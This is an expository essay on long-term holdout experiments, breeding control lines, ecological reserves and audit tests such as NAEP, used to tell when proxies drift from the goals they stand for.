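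Google's search advertising team wanted to separate what users learn over time from how they respond immediately. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that the effect seen during an experiment does not always predict the final one. They studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), their summary of the work, defines these as changes in how likely users are to interact with the ads on Google's results page.

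The simplest version of their design has three groups and two periods. One group sees the old ads throughout, another sees the new ads throughout, and the last switches from old to new at the start of the second period. In that period, the last two groups see the same ads and differ only in their experience of them. If people with longer experience click on 3.8% of the ads and newcomers click on 4%, experience has reduced clicking by 5%. The estimate of learning is

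learned effect = T₂ − T₃,

where T₂ is the second-period average for the group that saw the new ads all along and T₃ is the average for the group that has just switched. The comparison needs a large pool of users and changes to the experimentation system. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method that uses only the first two groups and measures how much the gap between them changes from one period to the next. This is reliable if the immediate response would have been the same in both periods. If people respond differently to an ad before Christmas, the cheaper method will count the seasonal difference as learning, while the three-group comparison will not.

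Hohnhold and colleagues found that users who saw more ads became less likely to click on them. Sigerson and colleagues note that on mobile devices these learned effects were still growing after many weeks. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a commentator's blog post, says that the work led Google to halve its advertising on mobile devices. If so, this is one of the few cases in which a long experiment visibly changed a company's main source of income.

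### How often effects change sign

Most participants at the 2026 workshop did not consider reversals a widespread concern, and they agreed that the public literature probably overstates how common they are, because reversals are more interesting than tests in which nothing unexpected happened. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who looked for an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. At Google, the short-run effect usually had at least the right direction. In a Pinterest test, the effect shrank but did not reverse. Badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

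The Netflix paper *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 altered versions. It used each member's first 14 days to predict a daily average over 63 days, then compared launch decisions based on these predictions with decisions based on the full 63 days. The two sets of decisions agreed about 95% of the time, and the early prediction never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at two months.

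The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because 79% of the two-month readings were not significant in either direction. The early method found 65% of the versions that qualified for launch at two months, and 79% of the versions it would have launched qualified. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, which builds in some agreement. A 63-day comparison cannot rule out a reversal that takes a year.

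Even so, Zhang and colleagues make a good practical case for short tests. If the early method finds 65% of the worthwhile changes, Netflix needs about 53% more tests to find as many as before. Cutting each test from two months to two weeks could in principle allow four times as many. The calculation assumes that the extra tests cost little, that new ideas remain as good as the old ones, and that the effects of different changes add up.

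The experts said reversals are more common in three circumstances. The first is a change to signals of content quality or relevance, as in the Facebook and YouTube cases. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people worked harder to refine their queries but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The second is "hyper-monetisation" in games, where aggressive charging raises revenue until players leave. The third is a pricing experiment in which customers' booking lead times distort the early results.

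These exceptions matter because they resemble the changes a team would make if it pursued a short-run proxy too hard. A team with a click target is tempted to relax its standards on clickbait, and a team with a quarterly revenue target is tempted to charge more. Reversals could therefore be rare among all experiments but common among the changes that cause proxy drift. Sigerson and colleagues also explicitly exclude the combined effect of many changes, so their conclusion neither supports nor contradicts what Spotify says about its cumulative holdouts. A sensible default is to trust the sign of an ordinary test unless the change reduces quality or takes more of users' money or attention.

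### Checking short-term proxies

Sigerson and colleagues think reversals are rare, but they still conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Platforms often predict long-run outcomes with a surrogate index, a formula that combines several early measurements. Checking those predictions requires experiments that run long enough to observe the later outcome, and even a few are valuable. Fitting the formula from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few.

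Fitting the index to ordinary user records instead is risky, because people with more free time may be active both this week and six months from now, whatever the company does. Pandora's records suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but its experiment showed an increase. Forecasts of this kind can also look too certain, because the usual confidence interval covers sampling error but not bias from factors such as free time.

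Past experiments can also mislead analysts who simply plot long-run effects against short-run ones, because the same people supply both measurements. If chance puts unusually keen users in the treated group, that group will look better in both the first week and the sixth month. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the group labels at random, so that no treatment has any true effect. The plot can still show a strong relationship, which comes entirely from shared error. Analysts can solve this problem by splitting each experiment into two random halves and taking the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other.

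Companies also do not choose at random which experiments to keep running. Teams tend to end ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the tests that continue have milder results. They reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for the most important changes because these holdouts are expensive. Staff may also extend a test because they suspect something that the metrics do not show. The long-running tests therefore include few clearly harmful changes, so a company can check its index far better on apparent successes than on failures. The claim that reversals are rare depends on much the same skewed set of tests, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

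A proxy that passed every past check can still fail once a team starts to aim at it. One workshop participant called this "metric gaming". Suppose that in earlier experiments, changes that raised use at seven days also raised it at 60 days, because people liked the product more. A team rewarded for seven-day use then starts sending a notification every seven days. More people open the app on the seventh day, so the proxy predicts a gain at 60 days, but people like the product no better than before. The earlier correlation held because satisfaction raised both numbers, whereas the notification raises only seven-day use. The team could detect the failure by comparing use at 60 days with that of a group that received no such notifications.

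Better forecasting methods reduce the need for long experiments but don't remove it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that many existing methods predict the lasting effect of something that has stopped, such as a training course or a marketing campaign. A product change usually stays in place and keeps affecting people, so the paper's method predicts each period from the one before, with the change still active. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested it on two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, each with more than a million users. They hid the later periods, forecast them, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. The method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts, but they could establish this only because WeChat had let both experiments run.

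### Groups that answered later questions

A long-running holdout can also answer questions that arise years after it starts. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users to measure the combined effect of its experiments. These users did not know they were in the group. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to study how much advertising reduces the value people get from the service.

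In 2022 the researchers recruited 53,166 users in 13 countries, 13,449 of them from the ad-free group, and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. The incentives gave people a reason to say honestly what the service was worth to them. The median valuation was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more, so the difference was not statistically significant. But people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

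These data don't show that time spent, a common proxy, diverged from value, which is closer to the target, because a 9.4% loss of value, about $3.00 a month, lies just inside the confidence interval. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either the annoyance is fairly small or some benefit of ads offsets it. Members of the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads had not driven many more people away. However, the system blocked most ads but not all, which would make the groups more alike, and four of the seven authors worked at Meta.

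In 2016, Twitter began ranking its feed by predicted engagement and kept some users on a chronological feed as a holdout. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2022 study of this holdout by Bandy and Lazovich found that the chronological group had about 38% fewer impressions a day and a roughly 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" impressions. In a shorter comparison in 2020, a chronological feed raised the share of "untrustworthy" impressions by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and reduced time spent by 20% and 10% respectively.

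These comparisons tested a whole ranking system, including its quality terms, against a mostly chronological one. They therefore don't isolate the effect of optimising for engagement, although the results seem to contradict the idea that it makes a feed worse. Facebook's minimal integrity holdout removed only some of the quality terms, so it is better evidence about what those terms do. Comparisons with the chronological groups also measure only the effects on readers. If people write angrier posts because the ranked feed rewards them, chronological readers will see those posts too, and the comparison will miss part of the harm.

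### How long to keep a holdout

The right duration depends on how quickly people respond to the change. According to the 2026 workshop, when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users may take around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, as the effects of Google's advertising changes roughly did, an early reading captures the following share of it:

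| Time since the change | Half-life of one month | Half-life of three months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 29% | 11% |
| One month | 50% | 21% |
| Three months | 88% | 50% |
| Six months | 98% | 75% |
| One year | Over 99% | 94% |

Effects on different outcomes in the same experiment can stabilise at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. A company that ended the experiment once the effect on subscriptions had stabilised would have underestimated the effect on listening.

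A reversal needs a quick effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. Suppose a change raises use by 0.4% at once, and a loss then builds up with a half-life of six months. If the loss eventually reaches 1%, the total effect turns negative after about four and a half months and ends at −0.6%. If the loss reaches only 0.5%, the total effect turns negative after about 14 months and ends at −0.1%. For a given initial gain and half-life, later reversals do less harm and are harder to detect in a group of a given size, which is a reason not to extend every holdout indefinitely.

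For most changes, a test of a few weeks is probably enough. Some platforms disregard the first few days, since people may click on something only because it is new or confusing. The msn.com button produced 28% more clicks at first, but the gain shrank rapidly each day, and Microsoft stopped the test to avoid annoying people who were looking for their email. A change to content ranking needs at least three months. For advertising, notifications or the removal of a quality filter, the cases above suggest running the test for a year, with measurements scheduled in advance at one, three, six and twelve months. If the last two measurements still differ by more than chance would explain, the company should continue the test. Where customers renew every 30 days, a test should cover several renewal dates.

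A cumulative holdout needs extra time at the end because its newest changes have had little time to take effect. Suppose a company ships changes evenly over six months, all with the same eventual effect, and half of each change's remaining effect appears each month. A reading on the last day then captures about 76% of the total effect. If the company ships nothing more to the comparison group for three months, the share rises to 97%. If half of the remaining effect instead takes three months to appear, the same wait raises the share from 46% to 73%. With a much longer wait, the old version may eventually differ so much from the current product that the comparison becomes less useful, as Spotify notes.

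A company that can run only a few long tests will tend to choose its riskiest changes. It should also pick a few ordinary changes at random and test them for just as long. Most of these tests will probably confirm the two-week result, but without them the company can't know how often its short tests are wrong.

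## Keeping breeding lines and plots of land as baselines for decades

Selective breeding works more slowly than a change to a news feed's ranking, which usually has most of its effect within a year. Each generation of chickens differs only slightly from the last, but the differences accumulate for as long as breeders keep selecting, so a useful comparison has to last for decades. Control lines are formally called "control populations", and poultry scientists also call them "randombred" lines. The best-known ones date from the 1950s, when companies began to breed broilers (chickens raised for meat) much more intensively.

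### Separating breeding from better feed

Suppose that hens in a selected line laid 200 eggs a year when a breeding programme began and lay 230 ten years later. In that time the farm has also bought better feed and improved its sheds. If control hens, hatched in the same week and living in the same sheds, have gone from 200 eggs to 212, the better conditions account for 12 of the 30 extra eggs and selection accounts for 18. In symbols, the averages of the selected line and the control line are

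S = G_S + E and C = G_C + E, so S − C = G_S − G_C.

G_S and G_C are the contributions of each line's genes, and E is the contribution of that year's feed, housing, weather and disease. E cancels out, so the breeder doesn't need to measure it. If the lines already differed at the start, the breeder subtracts that difference too.

The subtraction needs two assumptions. The control line's genes must stay as they were, and better conditions must add the same amount to both lines. Scientists can test the second assumption by giving both lines both kinds of feed. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) reports such an experiment by the American poultry scientist Gerald Havenstein and his colleagues. They compared the Athens-Canadian Randombred, a control line from 1957, with the Ross 308, a commercial broiler of 2001. Each line received feed typical of 1957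 or of 2001. At 42 days the birds had these average weights:

| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 control line | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 commercial broiler | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The new bird on new feed outweighs the old bird on old feed by 2,133 g. Poultry scientists usually attribute 85 to 90% of such gains to genetics, but the share depends on the feed used for the comparison. The gap between the lines is 1,587 g on the 1957 feed, or 74% of the total, and 2,094 g on the 2001 feed, or 98%. The average is 86%. The shares differ because the effect of feed depends on the bird. Modern feed added 39 g to the old bird and 546 g to the new one, so about 507 g of the gain came from combining the new bird with the new feed, which a trial using only one feed would have missed.

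Control lines from several dates can also show when a change happened. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers at the University of Alberta raised control lines from 1957 and 1978 alongside a 2005 commercial broiler, all on modern feed. At 56 days the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg. For birds of a given size, the main breast muscle was no larger in the 1978 line than in the 1957 line, but it was much larger in the 2005 birds. The change in proportions therefore came after 1978, although weight at 56 days had already doubled by then. Over roughly the same period, American companies went from selling most chickens whole to selling most as parts or processed meat.

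### Which harms the control lines exposed

Farmers could see that their birds were lame without comparing them to an unselected flock. Canadian Poultry's *Broilers in the New Millennium* attributes an increase in lameness in the 1980s mainly to tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage near the end of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. Minerals in the feed and the lighting in the sheds also affected the disorder, so farmers could reasonably have blamed either one.

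*Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues, 1994) used an earlier two-by-two experiment to separate the effects of breeding and feed. Among commercial birds, 48.6% had the leg disorder on 1991 feed and 25.6% had it on 1957 feed. In the control line, the rate was about 1.2% on either feed. Without the control line, the experiment would have shown only that modern feed nearly doubled the rate in commercial birds. With it, the researchers could see that modern birds returned to the old feed would still have the disorder at about twenty times the old rate. Breeders have since made leg health a separate selection goal.

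In the same experiment, 9.1% of the commercial birds had died by 42 days, against 3.3% of the controls. Most of the commercial deaths came after three weeks, from "flip-overs", in which a bird dies suddenly on its back, and from ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* attributes ascites to a heart and lungs that have not grown to match the muscles' greater need for oxygen. The gap in deaths would probably have remained if the birds had been compared at the same selling weight instead of the same age, because most of the control deaths in 1994 came before three weeks of age. Comparing at the same weight is arguably fairer, since it allows the slower-growing control more time to die. In the 2003 experiment, the modern bird took 32 days to reach 1.8 kg and the control would have taken 101.

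These results do not mean that fast growth must damage the heart, an inference that *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against. In the 2003 experiment, mortality was low in both lines, although the controls died at about half the rate of the modern birds.

Some harms went unnoticed for years because nobody was looking for them, and a control line can't help with that. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (Yimiletey, Velleman and Yu, 2026) reports that breast muscle makes up about 9% of body mass at five weeks in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern one. Scientists first described "wooden breast", a condition in which the muscle becomes hard and fibrous, in 2014. Poultry scientists had by then kept control lines for more than half a century, but the lines could help to establish that selection contributed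 to the condition only after someone had noticed it.

Control lines can also reveal weaknesses that normal farm conditions hide. Abdelli, Ramser and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Cyclic Chronic Heat Stress on the Expression of Nutrient Transporters*, kept birds from 1950s, 1995 and 2015 lines at a comfortable temperature for four weeks, then exposed half of them to 36°C for eight hours a day. Heat reduced feed intake and weight in the two newer lines but had no significant effect on either measure in the 1950s line. A breeder who tested birds only in cool sheds would record the newer lines' faster growth but miss their greater sensitivity to heat.

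Fertility is a clearer case in dairy cattle. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield in American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. National records showed both trends, but cows' feed, housing and workload had also changed. The University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd of Holsteins since 1964. O'Brien (2009), in *ARS Scientists Study Holstein Milk Production, Fertility*, reports that comparing DNA from this herd and selected cattle revealed a genetic link between higher yields and lower fertility. This is good supporting evidence, but with a single control herd, some DNA differences will be due to chance rather than selection.

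A proxy can easily mislead even when there is a control, as data from the same herd show. The University of Minnesota (2023) says its unselected cows are more resistant to mastitis, an infection of the udder. Yet Heins, Pereira and colleagues report that these cows had a worse somatic cell score, 3.2 against 2.5 for contemporary cows. This score measures the concentration of cells in the milk and usually rises with infection. But the contemporary cows also gave more milk in their first lactation, 6,563 kg against 4,114 kg. The score goes up by one each time the concentration doubles, so if both herds' udders shed the same number of cells, dilution alone would lower the contemporary cows' score by about 0.7. Since this would account for the entire difference, the score gives little reason to doubt the university's claim.

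### How a control line changes

The other assumption, that the control line's genes stay as they were, is never quite true. Each chick inherits a random half of each parent's genes, and some birds leave no offspring. In a small flock, gene variants become more or less common by chance, and some disappear. Geneticists call this genetic drift, and it should not be confused with proxy drift. Its usual measure is the inbreeding coefficient F, the probability that the two copies of a gene in one bird both descend from a single copy in the founding flock. If m males and f females breed in each generation, inbreeding increases by about

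ΔF = 1/(8m) + 1/(8f).

With 50 males and 50 females, ΔF is 1/400 + 1/400, or 0.5% per generation. Each generation loses this fraction of the remaining variation, so after t generations F = 1 − (1 − ΔF)^t. After 60 generations, which take about 60 years in a flock that breeds once a year, F is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%.

The number of males strongly affects inbreeding, because half of every chick's genes come from its father. A flock of 10 males and 90 females costs about as much to keep as one with 50 of each, but its inbreeding would reach 57% after 60 generations. Keepers can slow inbreeding by replacing every male with one of his sons and every female with one of her daughters, a scheme that Gowe, Robertson and Latter set out in *The design of poultry control strains* (1959). With 50 of each sex, this halves the rate, and inbreeding reaches about 14%. Brugaletta, Greene and colleagues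 at the University of Arkansas describe control lines that mate at random, except that full and half siblings never mate, in *Effect of Cyclic Heat Stress on Hypothalamic Oxygen Homeostasis and Inflammatory State* (2022). That rule mainly postpones inbreeding, since all the birds in a closed flock eventually become related.

Drift also shifts a trait's average in an unpredictable direction. The standard deviation of the shift is √(2F) × σ_A, where σ_A is the trait's genetic standard deviation in the founding flock. For a 540 g bird, σ_A might be about 40 g, so a typical shift after 60 generations would be around 30 g. This is tiny compared with a gap of 2 kg, but it could obscure a single year's genetic progress. The Alberta researchers found that their 1957 line weighed about 45 g less at 42 days than reported in 1959, and that the 1978 line weighed about 130 g less than its founding population.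 Drift could explain part of this, as could differences in feed or housing, but nobody can now recreate the original conditions to check.

Inbreeding causes a more awkward problem because its effects tend to go in one direction, generally reducing fertility, hatching and survival. An inbred control line therefore makes the selected line's fertility look better by comparison and hides part of the damage that the comparison is supposed to detect. Unintended selection adds to the problem by adapting the control line to the research farm over decades, since birds that cope well there leave more chicks and staff may prefer healthier birds as parents without meaning to. For these reasons, a large difference in growth or leg disorders is much more convincing than a small one in fertility.

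### Land left alone

The American ecologist Aldo Leopold argued for a similar baseline in his 1941 essay *Wilderness as a Land Laboratory*. He thought people were treating the symptoms of sick land, such as eroding soil and outbreaks of pests, without knowing how healthy land worked. He argued that a science of land health needed a "base datum of normality", and that wilderness was the best one available. Every region needed its own wilderness, in his view, because nobody could learn how land in Montana works by studying the Amazon.

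The oldest continuous plots of this kind are at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. Its founders, John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert, sowed wheat on a field called Broadbalk in 1843, and one strip has had no fertiliser or manure since, though staff still plough and sow it. That strip yields about one tonne of grain per hectare, while the best-fertilised strips now yield more than six. In 1968 the station replaced its old long-strawed wheat with a modern variety. Over the following years, yields roughly doubled on the well-fertilised strips but changed little on the unfertilised one. As with the chickens, the improved breed needed better feeding to show much benefit.

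Rothamsted's Park Grass experiment gives clearer evidence of a proxy diverging from other things people value. Lawes and Gilbert began it on a meadow in 1856 to find out which fertilisers increased hay yield. Several did, and a farmer who recorded only the weight of hay would have seen an improvement, but the fertilisers also changed which plants grew there. The unfertilised plots still contain around 40 species, while some plots that have received heavy doses of ammonium sulphate, which acidifies the soil, have only a handful.

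Foresters use strict reserves as baselines, where nobody fells trees, plants new ones or removes dead wood. The Prussian and Saxon foresters in Scott's account often had no such stand left for comparison. *Dead wood in European beech forest reserves* (Christensen, Hahn and colleagues, 2005) reports an average of 130 cubic metres of dead wood per hectare across 86 reserves. European forests managed for timber commonly hold around a tenth of that, because managers remove trees before they die of old age. This leaves less habitat for the many fungi and beetles that live only in dead wood.

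The effect on the total number of species is smaller. *Biodiversity Differences between Managed and Unmanaged Forests* (Paillet, Bergès and colleagues, 2010) combined 120 comparisons from 49 European papers and found slightly more species in unmanaged forests. Fungi, lichens, mosses and beetles that depend on dead wood did worse under management, while vascular plants, which include flowering plants and ferns, did better. The gap between managed and unmanaged forests widened with the time since felling stopped. Many of the unmanaged forests were therefore still recovering, so using them as baselines probably underestimates the losses from management.

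### Fished waters and shifting baselines

A no-take marine reserve bans all fishing in part of the sea. *Biological effects within no-take marine reserves* (Lester, Halpern and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 124 reserves in 29 countries. On average, the total weight of the organisms studied was 446% higher with protection than without it, there were 166% more individuals per unit area, and individuals were 28% larger. These figures combine comparisons with nearby fished waters and comparisons with the same waters before protection. Results varied widely between reserves.

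A marine reserve at Leigh, in northern New Zealand, revealed an effect of fishing that catch records would not have shown. Large areas of reef there had no kelp and many sea urchins, which eat kelp. The government closed the area to fishing in the 1970s, and snapper and lobsters, which eat urchins, became more common. *Changes in community structure in temperate marine reserves* (Babcock, Kelly and colleagues, 1999) reported that urchin-dominated bare rock covered 14% of the available reef in protected areas and 40% in unprotected ones. Someone who had seen only the fished coast could easily have mistaken the bare rock for the reef's natural state.

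The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this kind of mistake in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks, which become its baseline. If a stock declines by 2% a year, three scientists with consecutive 30-year careers each see it fall by 45%, but over the full 90 years it falls by 84%.

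Pauly suggested taking old anecdotes more seriously as data, such as a colleague's story of a grandfather whose mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, kept catching bluefin tuna. Later evidence supports Pauly's account. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. When asked which species had once been abundant but were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

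A holdout preserves a baseline only from the date it starts. The reserve at Leigh began after generations of fishing, so it shows how far the reef can recover, which may be short of its original state. The 1957 chickens had already been domesticated for a long time and deliberately bred, so Arkansas keeps jungle fowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, alongside its control lines.

### What reaches a reserved plot

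Outside influences do less harm to a comparison when they affect both sides equally. A warmer climate, like a year of good feed for the chickens, can affect both sides. If it raises growth by the same amount in a reserve and in the managed forest next to it, the difference between them still measures the effect of management, although the reserve no longer shows what the forest was like in 1900. The comparison becomes biased if the two sides respond differently, for instance because drought kills the reserve's old trees more readily than young plantation trees.

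Airborne nitrogen does more damage at Rothamsted because the unfertilised plots are supposed to go without added nitrogen. Traffic, power stations and livestock release nitrogen compounds that fall on every field. In the 1990s Rothamsted scientists estimated that its wheat received more than 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare from the air each year, while the grain in a one-tonne crop contains only about 20 kg. For some decades the unfertilised plots were therefore lightly fertilised from the air, and comparisons with them understated the effect of fertiliser.

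Cleaner technology later reduced the pollution. In *Grassland biodiversity bounces back from long-term nitrogen addition* (2015), Storkey, Macdonald and colleagues found that the number of species on Park Grass rose between 1991 and 2012 as less nitrogen fell from the air. The pollution had affected even the unfertilised plots, which partly recovered. The researchers knew this because they had records of the plots over time and of the pollution. They could not have learned it from a single comparison between fertilised and unfertilised plots.

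Wind, light, seeds and animals from the surrounding land also disturb small plots at their edges. If these effects reach a distance d into a square reserve with sides of length L, the undisturbed share of its area is (1 − 2d/L)². Edge effects in tropical forest often extend about 100 metres. At that depth, 64% of a 100-hectare reserve is undisturbed, compared with about 14% of a 10-hectare reserve and none of a reserve of 4 hectares or less.

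Reserve boundaries don't keep out invasive species. Ash dieback, a disease caused by a fungus from East Asia, has killed ash trees across Europe in both reserves and managed forests. A strict reserve's rules can further distort the comparison, because managers may fell infected trees or plant replacements outside the reserve but not inside it. Part of the later difference between the two then comes from how each was managed in response to the disease, rather than from ordinary timber management.

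A marine reserve can also change the waters outside that scientists compare it with. If a government closes 20% of a fishing ground and the same amount of fishing continues in the remaining 80%, that area receives 25% more fishing per square kilometre. Suppose this extra fishing reduces fish density outside to 44 tonnes per square kilometre, when it would have been 50 without the closure. If density in the reserve recovers to 100 tonnes, a survey will show 2.3 times the density inside as outside, but the reserve will have only twice the density it would have had without the closure. Fish that swim out of the reserve shrink the measured difference by raising density outside and lowering it inside. Comparing the reserve with more distant waters reduces both errors, but those waters may differ in depth, currents or habitat.

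### Where reserves are placed

A software company can assign its holdout at random, but governments rarely choose reserves that way. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) examined protected areas in 147 countries and found that they tend to lie on higher and steeper land, farther from roads and cities. Farmers and loggers would often have left such land alone anyway. A reserve on a remote mountainside may therefore have more forest than the valley below for reasons unrelated to its protection.

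The bias can also go the other way. In the Galápagos Islands, fishers, tourism operators and conservationists negotiated which waters to close. *Bias in evaluating the effects of marine protected areas* (Edgar, Bustamante and colleagues, 2004) analysed surveys from before the authorities enforced the closures. Sea cucumbers, the most valuable catch, were already much denser in the zones that were to stay open. Scientists who surveyed only afterwards might have concluded that protection reduced the number of sea cucumbers.

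With a survey from before the closure, scientists can correct for initial differences between areas, as a breeder does for two lines that differed at the start. Suppose a reserve had 40 fish per hectare before it closed and has 90 now, while a fished area nearby went from 20 to 30. The gap is now 60, but 20 of that predates the closure, so the estimated effect of protection is 40 fish per hectare. This assumes that the two areas would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible when the areas are similar and scientists have several earlier surveys to check.

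Many older reserves have no such survey. For these, analysts can match each protected site with an unprotected one of similar slope, soil and distance from roads. In *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation* (2008), Andam, Ferraro and colleagues used this method to study deforestation in Costa Rica between 1960 and 1997. They estimated that about 10% of the protected forest would have been cleared without protection, and that conventional comparisons overstated the forest saved by more than 65%. Matching corrects only for recorded characteristics. If officials chose a valley because its forest was unusually old, and no map shows the age of the trees, analysts will still attribute that difference to protection.

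## Keeping a second measure on which no reward depends

Control lines and reserves need something that the optimisation has left alone. American public schools have had almost nothing like that since 2002, when the No Child Left Behind Act made every state test its pupils in reading and mathematics and penalised schools with poor results. Researchers who wanted to know whether rising scores meant better-educated children could not compare the scores with those of schools outside the system, but they could give pupils a second test that had no consequences.

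A test on which no reward depends is an audit measure. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, but if teachers have merely prepared them for one particular test, most of the gain should appear on that test alone.

### How preparation for one test separates the two measures

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) treats a test score as a function of many "performance elements". Some are topics, such as fractions, and others are incidental, such as familiarity with a certain style of graph. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score rises when performance on that element improves slightly. It also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusions people draw from the score.

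Nobody can state inference weights exactly, but a simplified version shows how drift arises. Let λᵢ be the test weight of element i and wᵢ its inference weight, with each set of weights adding up to one. If performance on element i changes by Δᵢ, then

gain in score − gain in target = Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) Δᵢ.

Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics and the state test covers the same six every year. Teachers move lessons from the other four topics to those six, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation. Pupils then answer 10 percentage points more questions correctly on the tested topics and 5 points fewer on the rest. The state test shows a gain of 10 points, while an audit test covering all ten topics shows a gain of 4. The pupils have improved on the six topics, but their state test score overstates their improvement in mathematics as a whole.

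Coaching inflates the score even within a topic. A preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers. A pupil who follows this advice may answer the test question correctly without being able to find the diagonal of a field measuring four metres by six. An audit test would not detect this inflation if its questions also had whole-number answers, so it has to differ from the rewarded test in incidental features as well as in topics.

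### State tests compared with NAEP

The usual audit measure for American state tests is the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, subject and grade, usually every two years. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no pupil or school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

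In the 1990s, Texas used its state test, the TAAS, to decide who could graduate and to help evaluate teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, while gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups. Fourth-grade mathematics scores also rose more on the state test, but the NAEP gains were large too, at 0.25 to 0.43, and well above the national trend. Texas pupils had made real progress in mathematics, but less than their state test scores suggested.

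The gap between black and white pupils in Texas also differed between the tests. On NAEP it was large and growing slightly, while on the state test it was shrinking and by 1998 was about half as large. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because pupils with nearly full marks on the state test had little room to improve.

Klein and colleagues had turned to the statewide figures because of an odd result in a smaller study. In spring 1997 they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these three tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. The correlations between these tests and the state test were only −0.07 to 0.21. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are a small and unrepresentative sample, but if the true correlation were 0.7, chance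 would rarely produce correlations so close to zero.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined individual test questions to find the source of the Texas discrepancy. NAEP includes questions that require written answers, and many of its multiple-choice questions allow calculators or rulers, but these differences did not explain why state scores had grown faster. Among fourth-graders, differences in skills and formats between the two tests did account for the extra growth, as one would expect if teachers had concentrated on what the state tested. The same differences did not explain the trend among eighth-graders, so their extra gains could have come from finer-grained coaching or from something else.

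To find out whether Texas was typical, researchers needed a fair way to compare tests with different scales. Changes in the percentage of pupils who reach "proficient", the usual comparison in news reports, depend on where officials set the pass mark. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) shows that Arizona's fourth-grade reading result on NAEP between 2003 and 2005 could be a rise of one percentage point or a fall of two, depending on the pass mark. Ho instead estimated the probability that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year would outscore one from the earlier year. This probability stays the same however a test spaces out its scores, and a formula converts it into standard deviations.

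Ho compared 82 state test trends for 2003–05, from 26 states, with NAEP trends. The average gain was 0.115 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.031 on NAEP, a gap of about 0.08. A pupil from 2005 therefore had about a 53% chance of outscoring one from 2003 on the state test and a 51% chance on NAEP. The state trend was more positive than the NAEP trend in 62 of the 82 cases. The average gap was too small to be statistically significant only in fourth-grade mathematics. Jacob's figures for four states in the 1990s also give a gap of about 0.08 over two years.

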